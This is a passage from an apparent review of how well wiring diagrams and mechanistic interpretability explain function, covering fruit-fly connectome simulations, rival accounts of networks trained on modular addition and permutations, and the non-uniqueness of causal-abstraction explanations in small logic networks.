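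*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Loesche and colleagues, 2025) also describes the wiring between Dm3 and TmY cells. Direct tests of how these cells respond are harder to find. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (Liew, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct physiological evidence of a preferred angle exists only for T4 and T5.

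Liew and colleagues tested Seung's predictions in a simulation of the whole FlyWire brain by presenting dark bars to cells that receive signals directly from the photoreceptors. As predicted, Dm3 and TmY cells responded selectively to the bars' angle. Across all the selective cells they analysed, the preferred angle differed by an average of 13.7 degrees from the one they estimated from the positions of each cell's inputs. This suggests that the rest of the network doesn't cancel the effect of those inputs. It is weaker evidence about real flies, because the simulation and Seung's predictions both start from the FlyWire wiring. Most of the simulated T4 and T5 cells hardly fired, which Liew and colleagues attributed to the bars being stationary. Two types of photoreceptor known for detecting colour also developed preferred angles, which could be a discovery or an artefact of the model.

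### Which neurons make a fly feed

Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole brain without training it. They gave every neuron the same properties, mostly taken from earlier measurements and models. If v is a neuron's voltage above its resting level and g is the combined effect of recent inputs, then

20 dv/dt = g − v and 5 dg/dt = −g,

with time in milliseconds. Each impulse from another neuron changes g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts. By these equations, one impulse through one synapse raises v by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if impulses arrive through about 160 synapses at nearly the same moment. The value of 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. No neuron fires until the experimenter stimulates some of them.

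When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the feeding tube on its head. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, and MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only one simulation out of 100.

They then stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model one at a time to predict which ones drive feeding. In the main laboratory test, they used light to activate a chosen cell type in flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They tested 106 cell types.

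| Model's prediction | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires (11 types) | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stays silent (95 types) | 4 | 91 |

The model identified 10 of the 14 cell types that have this effect, with only one false alarm. Its overall accuracy of 95% is less impressive, because so few types have the effect that guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%.

The result for a class of taste neurons called Ir94e was more surprising, because researchers had thought that these neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, they inhibited MN9, but not enough to stop it from responding to strong sugar. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar, but the response to strong sugar remained. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed both responses, as the model had also predicted.

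The model also worked for antennal grooming, which flies do after something disturbs their antennae. It identified the main neurons that physiologists had already found in this circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to one of these cells, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses activated the cell strongly, and imaging in flies confirmed this. The direct synapse counts would not have predicted so large a difference. The difference disappeared in the model when Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons on an indirect route.

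Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the 106 cell types. The model missed a cell type that probably promotes feeding by inhibiting an inhibitor, because the model's neurons are silent at rest and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also misjudged a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disrupted, only in Usnea, a gene that neurons need to produce neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Its effect on feeding seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the connectome does not show.

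Other researchers have since used the model to study how feeding interacts with walking. Shiu and colleagues report that these researchers correctly identified cells that regulate walking by stimulating sugar-sensing and locomotion neurons together.

### How much came from the wiring

None of these predictions came from wiring alone.

| Study | What the researchers assumed about function | What else they added to the wiring |
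|---|---|---|
| Lappalainen and colleagues | The circuit detects motion; light enters at the photoreceptors; certain later cells carry the result | Signs; cell types; a simple model of neurons and synapses |
| Seung | The cells serve vision; Tm1 and similar cells respond to small areas, according to recordings; similar wiring in the cortex may serve orientation | Signs; the assumption that a cell adds up its direct inputs |
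| Shiu and colleagues | Which cells sense sugar, water, bitter substances and touch; which cells trigger feeding and grooming | Signs; one set of neuron properties; one synapse strength; no activity at rest |

These results count against the view that wiring reveals little about function, because they required only modest assumptions. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed one task and obtained predictions for 64 cell types, about half of which had no established preference for light or dark. Shiu and colleagues did not assume any computation. They needed to know only what the cells at the two ends of a pathway do, and could then use the wiring to identify which of the thousands of cells in between matter. With Ir94e, they also corrected a belief about what a sensory neuron does for the animal.

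But the researchers mostly predicted roles within a function they already had in mind, as Vishwanathan and colleagues did for eye movements in the zebrafish. Nobody started with an unlabelled part of the brain and worked out that it detects motion or controls feeding. Seung came closest by proposing a function for cells whose purpose was unknown, but he knew that they received signals from the eye, and his proposal goes well beyond what anyone has tested.

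Wiring seems to be most informative about where signals go. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* reports a simulation of a fly larva's brain with no fitted parameters. Almost any wiring with the same numbers and strengths of connections amplified its input about as much, but which neurons the input reached depended on the exact connections. This may explain why a wiring diagram was so useful for tracing a route from sugar to a motor neuron, but didn't determine the rhythm of the lobster's stomach. The order and timing of bursts depend on precise parameters, while a signal can often reach a cell without them.

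### Putting the connectome in a body

More recent models connect the fly's brain to a simulated body. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the connectome as the structure of a network trained to control the body. They kept the connections fixed and trained each neuron's properties and the links to the senses and muscles. They first trained the network to imitate a conventional artificial network that could already move the body, then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements.

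The controller learned to walk, turn and fly. In the fastest turns its average angle error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a network with shuffled connections in which each neuron kept its numbers of inputs and outputs, and 13.9 for a conventional network with more adjustable parameters. The fly's wiring therefore seems to suit the task, but this is weak evidence about how a fly walks, since the other networks also learned to steer. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, whereas Seung treated it as inhibitory in the fly, as did Lappalainen and colleagues. If glutamate is mostly inhibitory, the controller learned to perform well with the signs of many connections reversed.

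Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a different connectome, covering the brain and nerve cord of another female fly, to build a network of 172,433 neurons with Shiu and colleagues' published parameters. They chose 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success before running each test.

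Seven pathways met the criteria, including those by which sugar excites MN9, bitter tastes suppress it, and cells that detect approaching objects activate an escape neuron. Four others worked only partly or under special conditions, and four failed. A pathway generally transmitted a signal if it supplied at least about 2% of the target's input synapses.

The earlier predictions about MN9 carried over only partly to another animal's wiring. Sugar-sensing neurons again activated MN9, but only when Minnick and colleagues stimulated them 200 times a second, and MN9 then fired just 1.9 times a second. The response almost disappeared when every neuron also received a little random background input. Water alone did not activate MN9, although it did in the model by Shiu and colleagues and does in thirsty flies.

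Some of the failures had identifiable causes. The escape neuron should activate a motor neuron for jumping, but the two share only 13 chemical synapses, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In real flies, gap junctions also connect them. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to represent these junctions, the signal reached the motor neuron. In the part of the brain that learns about odours, 68% of one class of model neurons responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. A neuron that normally inhibits this class also had the wrong sign in the model, because software had misidentified its transmitter. To correct the proportion of neurons responding, the output of one group of cells had to be weakened to 15% of its original strength, and nobody could have derived that change from the wiring diagram alone.

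The untrained network guided simulated flies around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. The flies reached 18% with shuffled connections, and 2% when Minnick and colleagues switched off the senses and replayed the original leg commands. The behaviour therefore depended on both the measured wiring and sensory feedback.

It also depended on rules that Minnick and colleagues wrote to translate neural activity into movement. They let the brain's odour-learning region influence steering because they knew that some of its output neurons promote approach and others avoidance. Their rule for the legs reversed the direction of turning. Activating the DNa02 neuron on one side of a real fly turns it towards that side, but in the model, stronger signals to the legs on one side turned the fly away from that side.

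## Networks that learned modular arithmetic: rival accounts of the same weights

Researchers studying a small artificial network trained on arithmetic, unlike those studying the fly's brain, know the task and every parameter, and they can try every possible input. But they don't know how the network does the task. Since 2023 several teams have proposed answers, and they have disagreed even about networks trained in the same way on the same problem.

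### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. Hours on a clock work the same way with a modulus of 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%, so by then it must have had a general method. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

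Nanda and colleagues proposed the following one, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency:

1. Represent each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p.
2. Combine the two inputs with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

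Adding the angles also takes the remainder, because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the angles are 154.3 and 257.1 degrees. They add up to 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after removing a full turn, which is the angle for 1. The table gives the scores for each possible answer.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
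| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. With a modulus of 113, the gap would be less than 0.002. Adding several frequencies widens the gap, because their waves all peak only at the right answer. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

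Periodic patterns in the network suggested this hypothesis. When Nanda and colleagues broke down the network's representation of its inputs into waves, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantial. The activity of the hidden units also rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. Periodic activity could mean many things, but in a network known to do modular addition, it suggests that numbers are represented as points on a circle.

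They then tested the hypothesis on different parts of the network. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. The combinations of hidden units that feed the output matched the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, which explained more than 90% of the variation in each combination. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Ablating any of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while ablating everything else reduced its error by 70%.

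The hypothesis also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and found that the general method had been developing for thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Accuracy rose suddenly when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, which weights inputs according to their content, while the other used constant attention, which weights them equally. Both learned the task perfectly and represented numbers as points on circles.

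Zhong and colleagues used the name "clock" for the method Nanda and colleagues had described. It requires multiplying cosines and sines of the two inputs, which ordinary attention can do. The second network has constant attention, which can only average the inputs, so the team looked for another method there and found one they called the "pizza".

The pizza method starts with the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication. The hidden units can supply these easily, since each one passes on its total input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

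|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The right-hand factor is the clock's score. The left-hand factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. The table compares the scores of the correct answer for four sums that all equal 1 modulo 7, with k = 1.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
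| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza method fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks get around this by using several circles, since inputs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

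Two measures help tell the clock method from the pizza method. The first, distance irrelevance, is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. It is near 0 if the score depends only on the difference. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. The second, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses should be the same for the pizza method but generally not for the clock method. Gradient symmetricity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

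When single circles in the constant-attention network were isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had considered only the clock formula could have dismissed the unexplained 25% as noise.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task represented numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

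### Two methods or one

Work published in 2025 cast doubt on the split between clock and pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the total input to a hidden unit in the first layer is usually close to

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. This formula contains no multiplication. The unit just adds a wave for one input to a wave for the other and cuts off the result at zero.

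Together, many such units can still produce either method's scores. Suppose each unit contributes to answer c with strength cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ). If φ and ψ vary independently from unit to unit, the average contribution is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is the clock's score. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the average is proportional to the pizza's score, including the factor that depends on a − b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with independent phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The proof does not show that training will produce such a network.

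In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined which phases networks learn. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs drove each unit most strongly. If a unit's phases for the two inputs are equal, it should respond most strongly when a = b or nearly so. Units largely did this in the designs with constant and ordinary attention. The phases were independent only in a design without attention that kept the two inputs separate until they reached the hidden units.

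Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, including one described as a clock. For a group of units with the same frequency, the pattern of inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the circle a clock would have produced. Moisescu-Pareja's group concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice."

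The evidence against a sharp split is strong, but the claim that the two designs are nearly the same is slightly overstated. Networks with ordinary attention differed clearly from those with constant attention in gradient symmetricity, though neither of the 2023 measures always distinguished the designs. A few units in the ordinary-attention networks also received a component that depended directly on a + b, so attention seems to do some of the multiplication.

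These results don't contradict most of what Nanda and colleagues measured. They fitted the hidden units' activity after the cut-off at zero, whereas the newer formula describes the units' input before the cut-off. Their tests showed that the hidden units together carry the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, which is also true if the units only add waves. The tests showed less about where the multiplication happens. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examined quantitatively how single-frequency units combine in two-layer networks without attention. The older account remains influential, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered.

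### Matrices or cosets

Addition modulo 7 is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the same set. When the rule combines three or more elements, the placement of brackets must not affect the result. One element must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five items, called permutations, also form a group, because one rearrangement followed by another is also a rearrangement. Unlike in addition, changing the order of two permutations can change the result.

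In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine pairs of permutations, and proposed a method that would work for any finite group. The method uses a representation, which assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, which makes the clock a special case.

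One representation of the permutations of five items uses 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange five coordinates. It splits into a one-dimensional part that never changes and a four-dimensional part that is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split further. Another irreducible representation assigns 1 to permutations made up of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

In this account, the network converts permutations a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer c by combining ab with the inverse of c and taking the trace of the resulting matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. With 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace is the number of items left in place. It reaches 5 only if the inverse of c undoes ab, which means that c equals ab and is the right answer.

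The evidence was similar to that for modular addition. Traces from two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 output scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the error by 70%. The same two representations accounted for almost all the structure in the input and output weights. Chughtai and colleagues also reported extracting the product matrices from the activity of the hidden units. Which representations a network used depended on its random starting parameters.

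Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a single hidden unit took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave item 5 in place. Combining each member of the subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move item 5 to place 1. There is one coset for each place item 5 can go, and together the five cosets contain all 120 permutations.

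An example from Stander and colleagues shows how a unit can use cosets to test whether two permutations, applied one after the other, move item 5 to place 1. They do if the first moves item 5 to some place k and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1.

| Place k | Input if the first permutation moves item 5 to k | Input if the second permutation moves the item in k to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
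| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If k is the same for both permutations, the inputs cancel and the unit is inactive. If the total is positive, the unit is active, so the combined permutation cannot move item 5 to place 1. A negative total also rules this out but leaves the unit inactive, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. Units for all 25 combinations of item and place are enough to identify the answer.

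More than 99% of the hidden units in 228 networks showed at least some of this pattern, and most showed it almost perfectly. Removing the units that did not show it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks trained on five items. Stander and colleagues also ran interventions inspired by causal abstraction. Reversing the signs of the inputs from one permutation reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing those from both left it at 100%, as they had predicted. They then replaced the cut-off at zero with an absolute value, so that units would respond to every mismatch. This reduced the error, a result the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

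They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the representation that consists only of 1 and −1. They explained the output scores by proposing that the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share. In the example, this is the number of items that ab and c move to the same place. It equals the number of items left in place when one combines ab with the inverse of c, which is the trace. Both accounts therefore predict the same pattern of scores, so checking the outputs could not have distinguished them.

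### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a stricter test. If an explanation of a network is complete, it should be possible to use it to prove how accurate the network is, without trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Construct an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
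2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the nearest wrong one in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because it makes the idealised network differ so much from the real one that few or no pairs pass step 4.

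Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Testing every pair of permutations showed that essentially all the networks were perfectly accurate. The coset explanation guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it does not specify how the hidden units would multiply matrices.

As the example above shows, the coset account requires a unit's inputs to cancel when the two places match, but does not specify how large their total should be when they don't. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 would work, but so would values so close together that a mismatch hardly changes the total. The account also does not specify how strongly each unit should affect each answer.

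Wu and colleagues filled these gaps by combining the two earlier accounts. In the four-dimensional representation, every permutation rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors. (For four items, the corresponding vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) The network has a unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, including each vector paired with itself. All 25 units use the same five values, v₁ to v₅, which come from projecting the vectors onto one direction. An active unit lowers the scores of permutations that make the move it has ruled out and slightly raises the scores of the others.

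Let y be the first permutation, x the second and z a possible answer. For these five vectors, the contributions of the 25 units add up to

score(z) = constant − Σ max(0, v_π(j) − v_j), summed over j = 1 to 5,

where π is the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and π(j) is the place to which it moves item j. If z is right, π leaves every item in place and nothing is subtracted. If z is wrong and the five values are all different, π moves at least one item to a place with a higher value, which lowers the score. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, every wrong answer loses at least 2. Because the score depends only on π, checking a single pair of inputs is enough to establish the idealised network's accuracy on all of them.

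This explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as trying every pair. The guarantee was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation, either because different units used different sets of values or because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Without these networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

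The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle from Chughtai and colleagues' earlier work. The more common one needs a set of only five vectors, and so 25 units, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 units.

All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported. The representation account was mathematically natural, covered every finite group and passed tests on outputs, weights and ablations. The coset account passed tests by intervention. Both accounts were nevertheless incomplete. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be true, the results still favoured it. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have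 refuted it.

Proofs have the opposite weakness, because a guarantee of zero may only mean that the person who wrote the proof allowed for too much error at some step. A high guarantee is still strong support for an explanation. The coset account got a zero even though it describes the hidden units correctly, if incompletely. Someone also has to translate the explanation into a proof, with no formal rule for doing so. So far the method has only worked on networks small enough to test completely, and testing them gives their accuracy without a proof.

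### The search for a common account

McCracken and colleagues tried to describe modular addition and permutations in the same way, using the Chinese remainder theorem. In the theorem's simplest form, two remainders can identify a number if the divisors have no common factor. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the number that the two cosets share.

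A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no useful cosets of this kind because it has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such set, and a few frequencies together leave a single number. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure.

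They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer leads all others by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and eight for a modulus a hundred times as large. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, a preference that the clock account gives no reason to expect.

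Because the account is so general, it leaves open most of the points on which the clock and pizza accounts differ. Its extension to permutations also relies on the coset findings of Stander and colleagues, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the many groups in between. They also do not know why networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes use every available frequency, while those that learn their own input codes, or have more layers, use only a few.

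Networks trained on modular multiplication show that periodicity can be missed when the numbers are listed in the wrong order. An earlier study had reported that these networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock analysis to this task with the discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third) means adding the exponents, which gives the fifth power, 5. A wave that is regular in the exponents looks irregular when the numbers are listed in their usual order.

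A network does not always use a circle for a cyclic task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues about the language model Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model reuses its base-10 mechanism for ordinary addition instead of using a separate mechanism with a modulus of 12.

Theorists are also trying to explain why training leads to these solutions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses how networks come to learn irreducible representations for any finite group. It is harder to predict which of these representations a particular network will use, because that depends on the random starting parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem and points out that two networks with equally low training error can behave differently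 on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned.

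## Small logic networks: counting the explanations that fit

Interventions wrongly favoured the coset account of one network. Researchers use the same kind of intervention to test many proposed algorithms, in a method called causal abstraction. If several explanations of one network can pass such tests, it matters how many there are. Researchers can count them in very small networks that compute logic functions by trying every candidate.

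### How an interchange intervention works

An algorithm consists of variables and rules for computing each variable from others. It is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network such that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) brought this idea from the theory of causation to artificial networks. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used it to describe many methods of mechanistic interpretability in common terms.

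The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network receives four items and has to answer yes if the left pair and the right pair are both equal or both unequal. The proposed algorithm first works out whether the left pair is equal, stores the result in a variable L, and then compares L with the right pair. The investigator suspects that a certain group of units holds L, and tests this in four steps:

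1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 1, 2, 3. The left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 4, 5, 6, 6. Now only the right pair is equal, so the answer is again no. Record the state of the suspected units.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those units with the recorded state and let the rest of the network carry on.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. L becomes "unequal", and the right pair is still 2 and 3. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the algorithm predicts yes.

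If the network's output changes to yes, the trial supports the hypothesis. The result is informative because neither input produces a yes by itself. But a different algorithm might produce the same result. For example, the units might hold a copy of the first item, and the network might do all the comparing later.

| Source input (base is always 1, 1, 2, 3) | Prediction if the units hold L | Prediction if they hold the first item |
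|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | No | Yes |

Only the bottom trial separates the two hypotheses. The formal definition therefore requires agreement for every base input b and source input s:

network(b, with the units' state taken from s) = algorithm(b, with L taken from s).

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses this condition as a training goal, to produce networks that follow a chosen algorithm. Perfect agreement is unrealistic in large networks, and according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers aim for approximate agreement instead. They usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would score 50%.

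### Circuit first or algorithm first

An investigator can find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. The search for an adder that Jonas and Kording imagined would start from the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that finding a circuit can be automated, but interpreting it takes a lot of manual work. They add that testing an algorithm can also be automated, but for complex tasks it is often unclear how to come up with a plausible one to test.

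In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues compared the two strategies on networks that had learned logic functions and were small enough to search exhaustively. Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Sun and Toneva summarise the result as a many-to-many relation between algorithms and circuits, in which one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

Duplicate units can create extra explanations for the same behavior. Suppose the exclusive-or network has two copies each of hidden units A (on if at least one input is on) and B (on only if both are). Each A adds 1 to the output's total, each B subtracts 2, and the output is on if the total is above zero. The four hidden units form 15 possible circuits, not counting the empty one. Nine of them compute exclusive-or perfectly, because any circuit with at least one A and one B works. Four of those nine have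 exactly one A and one B, so neither unit can be removed.

Each of these four circuits also has several interpretations. The output is on when A is on and B is off, so it may compute "A and not B" or "A differs from B". These rules disagree only when B is on and A is off, which no input can cause. An investigator can also treat either state of a hidden unit as "true", so that A being off means "neither input is on". Two rules for the output and two choices for each hidden unit give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 interpretations of each circuit, or 32 altogether.

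Interchange interventions rule out half of these explanations. Taking A's state from the input 0, 0 and B's from the input 1, 1 creates the combination that never occurs naturally. The output stays off, which is consistent with "A and not B" but not with "A differs from B". The remaining 16 explanations differ only in which copy of a unit they include and which state is labeled true, so most people would regard them as one explanation.

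Starting from an algorithm also leaves ambiguity. One hypothesis is that the network counts the active inputs and checks whether the count is odd. In a circuit of one A and one B, the count is A plus B. Copying both units' states from a source input always gives the source's answer, as the counting algorithm predicts, so this hypothesis passes as well. The tests do reject some algorithms, such as one that checks separately for "input 1 without input 2" and "input 2 without input 1". It fails because the hidden units respond identically in the two cases.

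### When the mapping can be anything

So far each variable has corresponded to particular units, but trained networks often spread information over many units. Suppose one unit's activity is p + q and another's is p − q. Neither activity alone determines p, but half their sum equals p. If p is 3 and q is 1, the activities are 4 and 2. To replace p with its value from another input, say 5, an investigator converts the activities into p and q, changes p to 5, and converts back, which gives activities of 6 and 4.

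This conversion is called an alignment map, and it has to be reversible. A popular method trains the map so that interventions on the network match the algorithm as often as possible. Researchers have mostly allowed only linear maps, which form weighted sums of activities as in the example. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and there is evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly.

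Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions and covers interventions with states that actual inputs can produce.

| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is endless | True of text and digital images |
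| Different inputs always produce different states in every layer | Almost certain for transformers before training, ignoring rounding |
| Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output | May fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
| The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's units in the right order | Likely for most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
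| The network performs the task correctly | Usually true of networks that people want to explain |

The reason is that the map can act like an enormous lookup table. If each state is produced by only one input, the table can list the value of any variable for that input, even if the network never computes it. After the investigator changes the variable, the table can supply a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match with the algorithm then comes from the map rather than from the network's own computation. Sutter and colleagues describe the proof as relying on an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

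To test how far this happens in practice, they trained small networks with three layers of 16 units to compare two pairs of items, each a short list of numbers. With linear maps, agreement with algorithms that compute the equality of one or both pairs dropped substantially in the third layer. An investigator might have concluded that the equalities were available in the earlier layers but not in the third. With a nonlinear map, itself a small neural network, agreement was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached more than 80% agreement even on untrained networks with random parameters.

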